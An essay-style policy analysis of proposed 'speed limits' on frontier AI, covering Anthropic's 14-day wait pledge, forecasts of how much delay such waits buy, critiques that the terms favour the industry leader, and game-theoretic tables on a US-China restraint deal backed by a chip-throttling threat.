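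Under the speed limit in the second essay, a company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. This is meant to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

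Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much time the waits would gain. The estimates fall in the middle of a wide range of outcomes.

| Length of the wait | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimates that the six-week training delay had an effect of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He thinks developers need many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs an international agreement.

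In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from a dangerous one. In that case, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

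The short wait is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a costly one. Parekh notes that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. This suggests that investors did not see the wait as much of a sacrifice. Still, the pledge is precise, and evaluators could check it. If they found that Anthropic had kept it through several new models, other companies would have some reason to expect Anthropic to keep a longer one.

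### Whose interests the terms serve

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which is currently winning the race, and that he would revise them if they hindered the company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices. He argues that staying in the lead also makes competitors race harder.

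The objection is stronger against some terms than others. Compulsory tests and audits burden small companies most, and they burden Anthropic less if it already does them. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier mainly restricts whoever is ahead and gives followers time to catch up. Limits that keep every company in its current position would benefit the leaders most. Followers might then reasonably prefer racing to mutual restraint, even with better verification.

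Companies may also be unable to agree on limits by themselves. Leicht mentions the argument that the president could use competition law to stop them coordinating. Government involvement would make such an agreement lawful and could give companies that distrust Anthropic some say in the terms.

### Throttling and second place

The same problem is more serious between states. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. In an earlier essay for Lawfare, they wrote that coming second in a race for military dominance "could mean annihilation" if war broke out. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development, then give up the threat in exchange for mutual restraint. The obvious way to throttle it would be to tighten controls on advanced chips.

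Suppose throttling would reduce Beijing's payoff by 3 whenever it raced, and a deal freezing it in second place would give it a payoff of 6.5 instead of 9.

| What the deal offers China | Critical belief without the threat | Critical belief with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Equal standing (R = 9) | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Permanent second place (R = 6.5) | None, since racing alone is better | 0.55 |

In this example, the threat can make even an unequal deal worth keeping, but only if China believes that throttling will stop when it holds back. If China expects to lose 3 whatever it does, all its payoffs fall by the same amount and the critical belief for the equal deal returns to 0.75. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Controls that stay in place whatever China does may preserve the American lead, but they give China no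 reason to hold back.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as divided between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, with a middle path more likely than either. Beijing may therefore find it hard to tell what it would gain from restraint. The threat of throttling China's chip supply would also weaken as China learned to make better chips, and China might race harder to reach that point. An agreement that depended on this threat could fail just as the two countries became more equal.

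China may eventually accept more than its present position suggests. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", but Singer thinks this reflects geopolitics more than a permanent stance and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. An article published by Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says the two countries are beginning to agree that AI safety is important.

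Better terms could make restraint worth more to China without any threat. States could promise to preserve the current balance of power, for example by sharing advanced models or giving each other a veto over new training runs. According to the paper on flexible hardware, a state that is behind would probably press for this early, while it still has military and economic leverage. A state that is ahead would much prefer to keep its lead and promise only that its AI will not threaten others, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Such a promise would require Washington to give up less, but it would be very hard to verify, and by the time anyone discovered a breach, China might be too far behind to respond.
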